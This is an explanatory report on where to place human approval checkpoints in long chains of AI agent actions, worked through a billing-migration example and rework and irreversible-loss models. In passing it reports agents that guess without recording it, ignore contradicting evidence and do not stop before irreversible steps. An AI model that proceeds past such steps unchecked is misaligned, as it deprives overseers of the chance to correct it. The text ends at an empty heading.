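# Where to place a human checkpoint in a long chain of dependent agent actions

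## What a human checkpoint can prevent and what it costs

A human checkpoint is a point at which an AI agent stops until a person has approved, changed or refused what comes next. Agents now carry out long jobs in which each step uses the results of earlier ones, and a person has time to look closely at only a few steps, so somebody has to decide where the agent should stop. A well-placed checkpoint catches a mistake while it is still easy to correct, but a badly placed one takes up the reviewer's time without catching anything, or comes after the damage. In computing, "checkpoint" usually means a stored copy of a system that an operator can restore. Here, "saved state" means that copy, and "checkpoint" always means one that involves a person.

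### Agents and dependent steps

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own work and tool use, unlike older software, which follows a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result and adjusts, repeating this until it finishes or needs a person. Its tools are the programs and services it can operate, such as email or a firm's expense software. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a message. A step in a plan may take one tool call or several hundred.

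If an agent makes an unchecked assumption at step two of a chain, later steps build on it, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian point out in *Designing for Doubt* (2026), and the agent usually leaves no record that it was guessing. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists a missing filter, a wrong ID and the wrong column of a table as typical first errors. Later steps reuse the faulty item as if it were correct, so the results can agree with one another and still be wrong.

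If an agent gets any one step right with probability *p*, it gets *t* steps in a row right with probability *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, as Sinha, Arun and colleagues set out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). At 0.99 per step, the chance of a run without errors is about 0.90 over ten steps and 0.89 over twelve, and it drops below one half at step 69. This calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects itself.

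Neither assumption holds up well. Sinha and colleagues had models look up numbers and add them to a running total, a trivial task, and found that accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. When they planted errors in the record of a model's earlier turns, its later turns got worse, though models that reason before answering did not show this effect. In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao (2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*) doubled the number of steps requested. Each time, accuracy dropped on the first steps, even though these were the same in the short and long versions. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore underestimate an agent's error rate on long ones.

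Self-correction has the opposite effect. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents built on seven models from 2025 and found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes independent compounding as a useful null model, not a confirmed law. The 0.90 therefore seems best used as a baseline that a real agent may beat or fall short of.

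### A firm changes its billing system

The example used throughout is a small firm that asks an agent to move its billing from an old system to a new one. The agent's plan has twelve steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Class | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the customer records | Reversible | Nothing has changed |
| 2 | Write the field mapping, a list that pairs each field of the old database with one in the new | Reversible | Discard the list |
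| 3 | Copy the records | Reversible | Delete the copy |
| 4 | Convert them to the new format | Reversible | Discard the converted files |
| 5 | Load them into the new system | Reversible | Empty the new system |
| 6 | Compare totals between the two systems | Reversible | Nothing has changed |
| 7 | Switch live billing over | Reversible | Switch back |
| 8 | Issue invoices | Compensable | Send credit notes |
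| 9 | Charge cards | Compensable | Refund the charges |
| 10 | Email customers | Irreversible | A second email can only apologise |
| 11 | Delete the old database | Irreversible | The firm has no other copy |
| 12 | Report to the owner | Nothing to undo | |

Suppose the old database stores each customer's price in one field and the period it covers, a month or a year, in another. At step 2 the agent maps the price correctly but overlooks the period, so the new system defaults to treating every customer as monthly. Steps 3 to 5 run without an error message. At step 6 the number of customers and the sum of all prices both match, because neither depends on the period, and the switch goes through. The invoices at step 8 look ordinary one at a time. At step 9 a customer who paid 600 euros in March for the whole year pays another 600 in June and calls the company.

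The mapping mistake is a latent error from step 2 until that telephone call. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses this term from dependable computing for errors that are present but not yet detected.

Real agents fail in much this way. Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each of 1,184 failed coding runs. The decisive error had occurred by step 7 in half the runs, half were past recovery by about step 12, and the first outward sign typically came around step 16. In one run, a command to change folders failed silently at step 2. The agent then built a whole website in the wrong place, and no error message appeared until step 23. The time for repair was shorter than the medians suggest. In the typical run, a single step lay between the decisive error and being past recovery, and in about 39% of runs there was none.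 However, "past recovery" means only that the agent did not recover in the rest of the run, and a person with a saved state might have done so.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, or around step 2 of a twelve-step plan. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. A reviewer would therefore often have had evidence to find, though it is less clear that they would have found it. The study's annotator, itself a Claude model, judged that human review would have reached the fault in 31 runs, compared with 70 for an independent judge reading the evidence the agents had ignored. Both numbers are estimates based on logs, because nobody reran the agents with either control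 in place.

### What can be undone

A step is reversible if the agent or its user can restore the earlier state exactly. It is compensable if nobody can erase it but a further action can offset it, as a refund offsets a charge. It is irreversible if neither is possible, such as when the agent sends a secret to an outsider.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) names three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly: somebody must have recorded that state in full, the person or agent concerned must be able to write it back without help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. A refund doesn't meet the third condition, because the customer has been 600 euros short for some days and may have missed a rent payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) similarly distinguishes an agent's working memory, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the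 outside world, which often stays changed.

Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, including one for actions that have no effect and another for damage that needs a human or an outside process to repair. Three are enough here, but an action's class depends on circumstances. Switching live billing back after step 7 is a clean reversal for about an hour. After a day, staff have entered new orders in the new system, and switching back would lose them. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same problem in their tests with text files. When somebody had edited a file after the agent, restoring the whole saved copy erased the later edit every time.

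Invoices are a borderline case too. A credit note can offset a wrong amount, but it can't undo the disclosure if the invoice shows one customer's address to another. Waghmare and Sufi's scale is stricter than the table above and treats any content deliberately delivered to outsiders as irreversible.

Two more terms describe the plan as a whole. A commitment boundary is the moment after which abandoning the plan has much worse consequences. The firm reaches one at the start of step 8. Giving up before then wastes some hours of computer time, but giving up afterwards means credit notes, refunds and awkward conversations. A point of no return is a commitment boundary that can't be undone once crossed. In the example, it lies at the start of step 10. Database writers call the step that crosses it the pivot.

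### Four places to check

The owner can give up-front approval to the whole plan before step 1. Some products are built around this. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Plan Mode in which the user reads, edits and approves the intended actions together. An owner who reads the twelve steps might well object to deleting the old database so soon, but can't review the mapping because the agent has not written it yet.

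Step-by-step approval requires the owner to approve each action before the agent takes it. The owner would see the mapping at the right moment, but would also have to review every other action. Anthropic concedes that when a task needs dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the prompts.

In an end review, a person checks the work once, after the last step. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial agents run to the end and rarely ask for confirmation along the way, so one early error can force a complete restart. For the billing firm, even a restart would fail, because the overlooked field was the only record of who pays yearly, and it was lost with the old database at step 11.

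The remaining option is to place checkpoints at chosen points in between, such as after step 2, before step 8 and before step 10. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend one rule for choosing them: the agent should state the consequences and ask before taking any action that creates a binding commitment nobody has explicitly authorised. An owner can also approve the plan at the start and still require a stop before the emails go out.

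### Two losses and the price of looking

A checkpoint can reduce two kinds of loss. The first is rework, the time spent finding a mistake, correcting it and repeating the steps that depended on it. Zhou and colleagues watched eight people supervise agents and repeatedly saw the same sequence of confirming, diagnosing, correcting and redoing. The later an error is caught, the more there is to redo. If the owner catches the bad mapping right after step 2, the agent rewrites one list. After step 6, it must also convert, load and compare again. After step 9, it has seven steps to repeat, on top of the refunds.

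Returning an agent to a saved state is often not enough, because someone still has to find the cause of the fault. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, and restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it. The billing agent, for example, would produce the same wrong charges if it were sent back to step 3 with the same mapping.

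The second loss is lasting harm, which is whatever remains after the rework is done. It depends much more on what the next step is than on how many steps the error has passed through. A checkpoint before step 10 stops misleading emails from going out and saves the old database, but it comes too late to prevent the wrong charges. Placing the checkpoint after step 2 prevents all of those charges but doesn't help if the agent later picks the wrong list of recipients.

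Checkpoints also have three drawbacks, the most obvious being the time they take from reviewers. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded harmless runs under a policy that asks before any action that is compensable or worse. The policy would have stopped the agent 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, compared with about seven times per run if a person had to approve every tool call. They did not measure how long people take to answer or whether they answer well.

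Stopping only before irreversible actions would require far fewer human reviews, if those actions are as rare as they appear. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model classified 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls as apparently irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The model assessed each call separately, so the figure doesn't show where in a chain these calls fall or how many earlier mistakes affect them.

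The second drawback is delay. While the agent waits between steps 7 and 8, the firm sends no bills, and new orders pile up in the new system, which makes switching back harder. The third is approval fatigue, in which a reviewer who has approved nine harmless requests is likely to read the tenth less carefully. An extra checkpoint can therefore lower the detection rate (the share of real errors a reviewer catches) at all the others.

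A checkpoint is worth having when the chance that an error has occurred by then, times the detection rate, times the loss that catching it would avert, exceeds the loss from stopping. If each step has a 0.99 chance of success, there is roughly a 9% chance that something has gone wrong before step 10. If the owner catches half of such errors, an hour of checking is worthwhile once the loss averted is equivalent to more than about 23 hours. Formal models refine this calculation, but even this simple version shows that the best place for a checkpoint depends on whether irreversible loss or rework matters more. If losing the customer records would ruin the firm, the first checkpoint belongs before step 11, which cannot be undone. If the firm keeps a backup that the agent cannot touch, step 11 becomes reversible, rework makes up more of the expected loss, and the case for checking the mapping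 as soon as the agent has written it is stronger.

Some of the evidence on where to place a checkpoint comes from mathematical models and from database engineering, where people have long had to decide what a program may undo. Product development and weapons programmes add experience with formal reviews before large commitments. The evidence on agents themselves comes from experiments with human reviewers, usage records, and reports of accidents and tests in which an agent did not stop.

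## Models that place checks to save rework

If an agent can redo every step of its plan and a mistake wastes only time, the remaining question is how many steps the agent should run between checks. Computer operators and factory managers have faced this question for more than half a century, and its simplest version has a short solution.

### The square-root rule

Let each step fail with probability *e*, let a check take as long as *c* steps, and let the agent run *W* steps between checks. Checking then costs *c*/*W* per step. An interval of *W* steps contains a mistake with a probability of about *eW*, provided that this number is small. The mistake can be anywhere in the interval, so on average the agent has to repeat half of it. That makes *eW* × *W*/2 repeated steps per interval, or *eW*/2 per step. Adding the two costs gives

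overhead per step ≈ *c*/*W* + *eW*/2

A longer interval makes checking cheaper and repeating more expensive. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −*c*/*W*² + *e*/2, equals zero, which happens at

*W* = √(2*c*/*e*)

At this interval, checks and repeated steps take up equal amounts of time, and the overhead is √(2*ce*) per step. The results below assume that a check takes as long as one step (*c* = 1).

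| Failure rate per step | Best interval | Overhead | Checks that come after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 steps | 45% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 14 steps | 14% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 45 steps | 4.5% | 4% |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. An interval twice or half the best length raises the overhead by only a quarter, so an owner can misjudge the failure rate by a factor of four and still do fairly well.

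The value of *c* matters as much as the failure rate, and it is rarely one step when a person does the check. If an agent's step takes ten seconds and an interruption takes five minutes of its owner's time, *c* is 30, and the best interval at a failure rate of 0.01 grows from 14 steps to 77. Only the fixed part of that time counts, such as putting other work aside and remembering what the job was. If the owner also has to read every step, that adds the same time per step however the checks are spaced, so it doesn't change the best interval.

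### Saved states in computing

The rule was developed for computers that crash. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, Young (1974) calculated how often a long computing job should save its state to minimise the time lost to saving and to rerunning work after a failure. In his example, an IBM 360/50 ran for nearly 15 hours between failures and took 15 seconds to save, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes. Young treated failures as random, although he remarked that in practice they cluster, because people believe they have fixed the cause when they haven't.

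*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) instead minimises the total running time of the job, including the time it takes to restart after each failure. Daly found that restart time does not affect the best interval, and that the simple rule gives too long an interval when failures are frequent. With a failure every 15 minutes and 5 minutes per save, the simple rule gives 12 minutes, but the better value is about 9. For an agent that fails at one step in ten, with checks that take one step, Daly's formula gives 3.8 steps instead of 4.5. The correction is negligible for reliable agents.

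Even spacing is best only if failures are equally likely throughout the job. *A survey on checkpointing strategies* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) explains that some machines fail most often at the start, so the gaps between their saves should grow over time. It is hard to say which pattern fits agents. The early faults in Wang and colleagues' failed runs are a reason to check early, but the falling accuracy that Sinha and colleagues measured would be a reason to check later.

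### Mistakes that only a check reveals

Young assumed that the operator notices a failure as soon as it happens, but an agent's mistakes are mostly latent, like the one in the billing agent's field mapping. Supercomputers have a similar problem with silent errors, in which a fault such as a flipped bit corrupts data without stopping the program.

*Which Verification for Soft Error Detection?* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2017) gives the best interval for this case as √(*μ*(*C* + *V*)), where *μ* is the average time between errors, *C* the time to save and *V* the time to verify. The formula for crashes has a 2 under the root, but this one doesn't, because a crash interrupts the interval halfway through on average, whereas the machine detects a silent error only at the end and has to rerun the whole interval. If saving takes no time and verification takes one step, the best intervals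 shrink to 3.2, 10 and 32 steps for the failure rates in the table above.

A reviewer who finds an agent's first wrong step can keep everything before it, so the agent repeats only half the interval on average. But the reviewer has to look through about half the interval to find that step. If diagnosing takes time *d* per step and redoing takes time *r* per step, the best interval is about √(2*c*/(*e*(*d* + *r*))). When diagnosing and redoing a step each take as long as an ordinary step, the best interval is the same 3.2, 10 and 32 steps as for silent errors.

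Silent errors also make saved states less dependable, because a copy made after the error contains it too. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculated this risk for a ten-day job that keeps only its last three saved states. They chose the interval between saves that minimised waste, the share of time in which a machine does no useful work. When each save took 10 minutes, the best interval was about 100 minutes, and the chance of ending up with no clean copy was 1 in 2,617. When saving was ten times faster, the best interval fell below 35 minutes, so the three copies covered less than two hours and the chance rose to one half. A firm that keeps three nightly backups has the same weakness if it discovers a mapping mistake on the fifth day.

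In their second model, Aupy and colleagues' remedy is to verify the state immediately before at least some saves. How often to verify depends on whether saving or verifying takes longer. If a save takes 6 seconds and a verification 100, it is best to verify at every third save. If verification is quick compared with saving, several verifications per save are better. Agents usually resemble the first case, because copying a folder takes seconds and a person's review takes much longer. It therefore makes sense to save after every step and have a person review the work only occasionally. The saved states also speed up diagnosis. Aupy and colleagues mention binary search, in which the reviewer opens the middle copy, decides whether the fault came before or after it, and repeats this on the half that contains the fault. With twelve steps, four looks are enough to find it.

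Verification can itself miss errors. A simple detector that Bautista-Gomez and colleagues cite catches about half of them. Suppose that a reviewer catches a share *q* of the mistakes at each check, and that a mistake missed at one check may still be caught at the next. On average, it then survives for 1/*q* − 1 further intervals, which raises the rework per mistake from *W*/2 to *W*(1/*q* − 1/2). The best interval becomes

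*W* = √(2*c*/*e*) × √(*q*/(2 − *q*))

At a failure rate of 0.01 per step, a reviewer who catches every mistake should check the work every 14 steps. If the reviewer catches only half the mistakes, the best interval falls to 8 steps and the overhead rises from 14% to 24%.

To choose among detectors, Bautista-Gomez and colleagues score each one by dividing the same fraction, *q*/(2 − *q*), by the detector's running time relative to that of a full verification and save. A detector that catches half the errors in a tenth of that time scores 3.3, while a full verification scores about 1 if saving is quick. Finding the best mix of detectors is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, but favouring the detector with the highest score came close to the optimum in their simulations. An agent's owner could apply this by running quick automatic tests between human checkpoints.

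All of this assumes that each check has an independent chance of catching a mistake, even one that earlier checks missed. That is doubtful for people and for many tests. For example, the billing agent could compare totals ten times and miss its mistake each time.

### Inspection on production lines

In *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, Lindsay and Bishop (1964) studied where to inspect items along a factory line, and how much to inspect at each place, to minimise the combined cost of inspection and scrap. They proved that the cheapest arrangement lies at an extreme point of the possible range. In the simplest case, this means inspecting either every item or none at a given place on the line. They found the best arrangement using dynamic programming, which breaks a long chain of decisions into stages and solves them one at a time.

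Unlike the square-root rule, this work accounts for stages with different defect rates and for the fact that a rejected part has cost more the further it has travelled along the line. For an agent, the equivalent is a human check just before a step that takes a lot of time or money, even if the last check was recent.

The best placement is harder to find when inspectors make mistakes. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) reports that the best policy at a stage usually has one range of conditions in which inspection is worthwhile and another in which it isn't, but that this pattern doesn't always hold. A rule such as "check whenever the risk of error passes 10%" is therefore a reasonable approximation but not always optimal. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that take time and can miss a failure. These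 schedules balance the cost of inspecting against the cost of leaving a failure undetected.

A production line makes the same part thousands of times, so its managers can measure how often each stage fails. The billing firm can't measure its agent's failure rates this way because it will change its system only once.

### A model of a person supervising an agent

Zhou and colleagues adapted these ideas to agents, aiming to minimise the user's total time. In their model, an agent has a plan of *N* steps. The work is either correct or incorrect after each step, which gives 2*N* states. The model also has a start state and a successful finish state, both of which are always correct.

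The system that schedules the checks can choose "execute" or "verify". If it chooses "execute", the agent runs the next step. Step *i* succeeds with probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> if the state is correct beforehand; otherwise the state stays incorrect. If it chooses "verify", the user checks whether the current state is correct. Between checks, the system can only calculate the probability that the state is correct, by multiplying the success rates of all steps since the last check. After the last step, the system can only verify.

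A check can take time in four ways. The user always has to confirm whether the state is right. If it is wrong, the user diagnoses the problem by going back to the last verified step and inspecting each later step in order until they find the first mistake. The user then tells the agent what to correct, and the agent redoes that step and everything after it.

Let *T*[*i*, *j*] be the expected time to finish the job if the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next look after step *j*. Let *V*(*i*) be the smallest such value over all possible choices of *j*. Then

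*T*[*i*, *j*] = confirm(*j*) + *P*(*i*, *j*) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) × (diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m*−1))

Here *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that every step from *i*+1 to *j* is right, *F*(*m*) is the probability that the first mistake is at step *m*, and the sum runs over *m* from *i*+1 to *j*. If the check finds no mistake, the job continues from step *j*. If the first mistake was at step *m*, the user pays for the repair and the job continues from step *m*−1, the last one known to be right.

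Zhou and colleagues leave the time spent stating corrections out of their calculation because it adds to the total time but doesn't affect where the checks should go. Moving the checks doesn't change how often each step fails before it succeeds, and every failure needs one correction. Restart time drops out of Daly's formula for a similar reason.

Their example has five steps with success rates of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every confirmation, diagnosis and redo takes one unit of time. The calculation starts at the end. Once the user has verified step 4, only step 5 remains, and the only possible check comes after it. Confirming takes 1. With a probability of 0.15 the step is wrong, in which case the user spends 1 on diagnosis and 1 on the redo and is back at the same point:

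*V*(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + *V*(4)), so *V*(4) = 1.3/0.85 ≈ 1.53

The calculation for step 3 uses this value, the calculation for step 2 uses that result, and so on back to the start. The table shows the expected time for each choice of next check if the user follows the best schedule afterwards.

| Last verified step | Check after 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
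| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best plan is to check after step 2 and again after step 5, which gives an expected total of 7.51. The user's confirmation at the first check adds 1, and the rest depends on what the check finds. With probability 0.49, both steps are right and 3.22 remains. With probability 0.3, the mistake is at step 1, so diagnosis and redoing add 3 and the job goes back to the start, with 7.51 still to go. With probability 0.21, the mistake is at step 2, which also adds 3 but leaves step 1 intact, with 5.48 to go. In that case, the next check comes after step 3 instead of step 5. Zhou and colleagues' published schedule is the same if its starting points refer to the next step to run.

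A user who checked after every step would need 8.96 units, and one who checked only at the end would need 9.68. The best schedule needs 16% less than the first and 22% less than the second. It places the extra check after the two weakest steps and lets the agent run through the last three, which all succeed in 65% of runs.

In the example, a step that the user has just corrected is as likely to fail as before, which is a rather pessimistic assumption about the user's help. The model does allow for new success rates after each correction. It also allows the system to start from benchmark results and gradually adjust each rate as the agent succeeds or fails.

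### How the schedule responds

Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing job in which confirming took 10 seconds, diagnosing 3 seconds per step and redoing 10 seconds per step. In one simulation, the first five steps succeeded 90% of the time, the next four 75% and the remaining seven 95%. The best schedule had more checks among the four least reliable steps. In another, the time to confirm rose from 5 seconds at the first step to 12.5 at the last, and the checks were further apart towards the end. Faster diagnosis or redoing also widened the gaps between checks, because mistakes took less time to repair.

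They also compared their schedules with random ones, in which every step has the same chance of becoming a check. For each of three kinds of job (online shopping, image editing and a cooking game), they tried many probabilities and simulated 5,000 runs per schedule. Jobs took longer with very few or very many checks than with a moderate number. The calculated schedule was slightly faster than the best random schedule, which had the same number of checks. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from using roughly the right number of checks, which agrees with the square-root rule, under which missing the best number by a little adds little time.

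The comparison is weak evidence about real agents, though, because the simulated runs followed the model's own assumptions, under which its schedule is optimal by construction. Comparing it with evenly spaced checks would have been a harder test, and anyone could set up those checks without estimating the success rate of each step.

### Workflows that branch

Some agents split a job into parts, handle these separately and combine the results, rather than working through a single chain. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies where to place checks in such a workflow, drawn as a graph whose nodes are subtasks. The checkers are language models rather than people, but a single check still multiplied a subtask's running cost by up to 53 and its waiting time by up to 29.

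To find out which nodes deserve a check, the researchers ran a workflow normally, then deliberately damaged one node by changing its instructions, removing part of the information it received or replacing its output with a faulty one. They mixed these faults in proportions taken from earlier records of failures. After each change, they reran everything downstream and measured how much worse the final result was. They did more than 15,000 runs on over 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and programming.

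Faults in the last node did the most damage, because nothing after it could correct them. Faults in the first node came next, since a misread instruction affects everything that follows. Nodes in between mattered less, and the vulnerable ones were those that combine many inputs. The number of later nodes that use a result made almost no difference. The rule is therefore to check the last node, then the first, then the others in order of how many inputs they have, until the budget runs out. Combined with a method for choosing a checker for each node, this raised accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checking.

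The rule is less useful for a simple chain like the billing plan, because it measures how much a typical fault harms the final answer, and a billing job does most of its harm in the steps before it. The rule ranks the report to the owner first, but that is the last step, so a check there is an end review. Reading the customer records ranks second, although the mistake is in the field mapping one step later. The comparison of totals might rank third because it takes data from both systems.

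*Sherlock* also reduces the delay that checks cause. The agent keeps working while the checker runs, and goes back only if the checker changes the result substantially. This cut running time by up to 48.7%. The billing agent could do the same, converting and loading records while the owner reads the mapping, because it can discard that work. But it would have to wait for the owner's answer before sending invoices.

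Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, approach the problem through the share of faulty work in a long pipeline. Each stage introduces a new mistake with probability *g*, and a check at each handover catches a mistake inherited from earlier stages with probability *ρ*. If *m* is the share of faulty work entering a stage, the share leaving it is

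*g* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *ρ*)*m*

If each stage has a 10% chance of adding a mistake (*g* = 0.1) and there are no checks, 41% of the work is faulty after five stages, 93% after 25 and practically all of it after 100. If checks at every handover catch a share *ρ* of inherited mistakes, the faulty share levels off at *g*/(*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*), which is 36% when they catch 20% of those mistakes and 16% when they catch 60%. Even weak checks therefore prevent total failure in a very long pipeline, provided that they occur at every handover. Perfect checks still leave 10% of the work faulty, because each one covers only the work a stage receives and not the mistakes added during that stage.

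In this model, a check is worthwhile if it takes less time than the hours lost to faulty work × (1 − *g*) × the probability that the input is faulty × *ρ*. For example, if faulty work wastes 20 hours, *g* is 0.1, one input in ten is faulty and the check catches 60% of faulty inputs (*ρ* = 0.6), the check can take up to 1.08 hours. The rule applies to one stage at a time and treats the share of faulty inputs as fixed. It therefore undervalues early checks, which lower that share for every later stage. Zhou and colleagues' backward calculation includes this effect.

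Anand and Singh also consider a test that uses few resources but relies on the same tool as the agent, so it gets worse when the tool does. This test is the better choice while the tool is probably working well. In one of their settings, an independent check that uses more resources is better once the probability that the tool has deteriorated passes about 35%. These results come from calculations and simulations with invented numbers, and nobody has tested the policy on working agents.

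### Where the assumptions fail

Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that only the user can correct a mistake. Real agents also correct themselves, as Zhao and colleagues saw in their coding runs, and Ro and colleagues found that later nodes often repaired faults from the middle of a workflow. If half of all mistakes are corrected before the user checks, the effective failure rate halves and the best interval between checks grows by a factor of 1.4. A model that ignores self-correction therefore schedules more checks than rework alone can justify.

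The model also assumes that the reviewer always notices when the work is wrong, which errs in the opposite direction by making the interval between checks too long. A detection rate of one half shortens the interval by a factor of 1.7, which slightly outweighs the effect of half the mistakes healing. Imperfect detection also makes it less safe to treat every step before a successful check as settled, as the model does. If the owner approves the billing mapping without noticing the missing field, later diagnosis starts after step 2 and never reaches the mistake.

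These schedules all need an estimate of how likely each step is to fail. The model's own uncertainty is an obvious source of varying quality. In *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, Yang (2026) had three small language models solve programming and mathematics problems, then used their uncertainty to choose which answers to check. Among the quarter of programming answers that took the most resources to check, 71% of those from one model, Qwen3-8B, were wrong, and the model's uncertainty barely helped identify which ones.

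Setting a separate threshold for each cost group helped in some cases and hurt in others. With a tenth of the full checking budget, it raised the share of checked programming answers that were wrong from 71% to 88% for the model LLaMA3-8B. On mathematics problems, the share fell from 52% to 32% for Qwen3-8B. Yang's solution is to test on a small sample whether separate thresholds help before using them. Placing checks at the weakest steps requires knowing which steps are weak, which is harder to find out than the rough average failure rate needed for evenly spaced checks.

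Time is an incomplete measure of the burden on the user, even when the agent can redo everything. Zhou and colleagues count the seconds the agent spends redoing its work as the user's time, which is right for someone who sits and waits. A user who does something else in the meantime loses much less and should check less often. Each check also disrupts that other work for longer than the check itself takes, which is another reason to space checks further apart.

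### More reliable agents need fewer of these checks

Under the square-root rule, a tenfold drop in the failure rate makes the best interval 3.2 times as long. The number of checks fell more steeply in Zhou and colleagues' simulations of the 16-step job. When each step succeeded at most 70% of the time, the best schedule had a check after almost every step. The number of checks fell quickly once the success rate passed 80%, and at 99% only the check at the end remained. A short plan cannot contain a fraction of a check, so the intermediate checks disappear once the best interval approaches the length of the plan.

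As the failure rate falls, checks become rarer per step, but not necessarily per job. If the rate falls from 0.1 to 0.001 per step and people then give agents jobs of 1,000 steps instead of 10, the number of checks per job rises from about 2 to about 22. As the table at the start of this section shows, reviewers will find nothing wrong at most of these checks, which adds to their approval fatigue.

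In the billing plan, with twelve steps that each succeed 99% of the time and every time in the formula set to one step, Zhou and colleagues' formula gives an expected overhead of 2.67 step-times for a single check at the end. Adding a check after step 6 raises this to 2.93. The extra check reduces the overhead only when the failure rate exceeds about 1.4% per step. So for a fairly reliable agent, a model that counts only rework favours a single review at the end, after the agent has charged the cards, emailed the customers and deleted the old database. The formula counts repeating each of these steps as one unit of time. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that future versions include mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be.

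## Models that place checks before irreversible harm

When a plan includes irreversible steps, the best place for a checkpoint also depends on how much damage the next step could do.

### The value of a check

The value of a check at a given point in a plan is

value = *P* × *q* × *L* − *c*

Here *P* is the probability that the work contains an error by that point, *q* is the detection rate, *L* is the loss the firm can still avoid if the reviewer finds the error, and *c* is the cost of the check.

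*P* rises along the chain because each step can add a mistake and nobody has corrected the earlier ones. *L* stays level while the agent takes reversible steps, since finding the billing agent's mapping mistake after step 6 prevents the same wrong charges as finding it after step 2. *L* falls at each commitment boundary because a reviewer can't recall invoices that have already gone out. The value of a check therefore rises with each reversible step and drops at each boundary.

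This example uses invented numbers for the billing plan. Each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the owner catches half of all errors, and a check takes ten minutes. If an error reaches steps 8 to 10, the firm loses 600 minutes to refunds and apologies, all counted as lost once step 8 begins. If the error is still there when the agent deletes the old database, the firm loses another 3,000 minutes.

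| Check just before | Chance of an error | Loss still avoidable (minutes) | Expected saving (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | 2.0% | 3,600 | 36 |
| Step 8 | 6.8% | 3,600 | 122 |
| Step 9 | 7.7% | 3,000 | 116 |
| Step 11 | 9.6% | 3,000 | 143 |
| Step 12 | 10.5% | 0 | 0 |

These savings do not subtract the ten minutes the check takes. Between two boundaries, moving the check one step later always raises the saving, so the best places are immediately before steps 8 and 11. Checking the mapping as soon as the agent has written it saves only 36 minutes, but this calculation leaves out rework, which is the reason to check that early.

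An owner with time for only one check should make it before step 11, even though any wrong charges have gone through by then. Making both checks saves about 216 minutes, or 196 after subtracting the owner's time. This is less than the sum of what the earlier and later checks save alone (122 and 143 minutes), because the earlier check removes some of the errors that the later one would have found. The earlier check halves the chance of an error from 6.8% to 3.4%, and steps 8 to 10 raise it to 6.3%. The later check then saves 94 minutes.

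The calculation assumes that repairs take no time. It also ignores the chance that the agent makes a new mistake after a repair and causes the same loss anyway, which would lower the 122 and the 216 by three or four minutes. More importantly, it assumes that the two checks are independent, so an error the owner missed before step 8 has an even chance of being caught before step 11. If the owner misses the same errors both times, the later check can find only mistakes made at steps 8 to 10. It then saves 43 minutes instead of 94, and the total falls from 216 to 165. The owner would gain more by asking a colleague to do the second check, or by testing something different, such as a sample of last year's bills.

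The check before the deletion is worth ten minutes if the failure rate per step is above about 0.07%, whereas the extra halfway check in Zhou and colleagues' rework formula needed a rate above about 1.4%. At a failure rate of 1%, the check before the deletion is worthwhile even if the owner catches only one error in 28. This matters because the detection rate of one half is a placeholder, and records of people approving agent actions leave the actual rate uncertain.

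The size of the loss matters just as much. If the firm has a complete backup that the agent cannot touch, the 3,000 minutes no longer count. A check before step 11 then saves nothing, and one before step 8 saves only 20 minutes. Making a backup may well take less time than either check, although ensuring that a step really is reversible takes some engineering.

### The value of waiting

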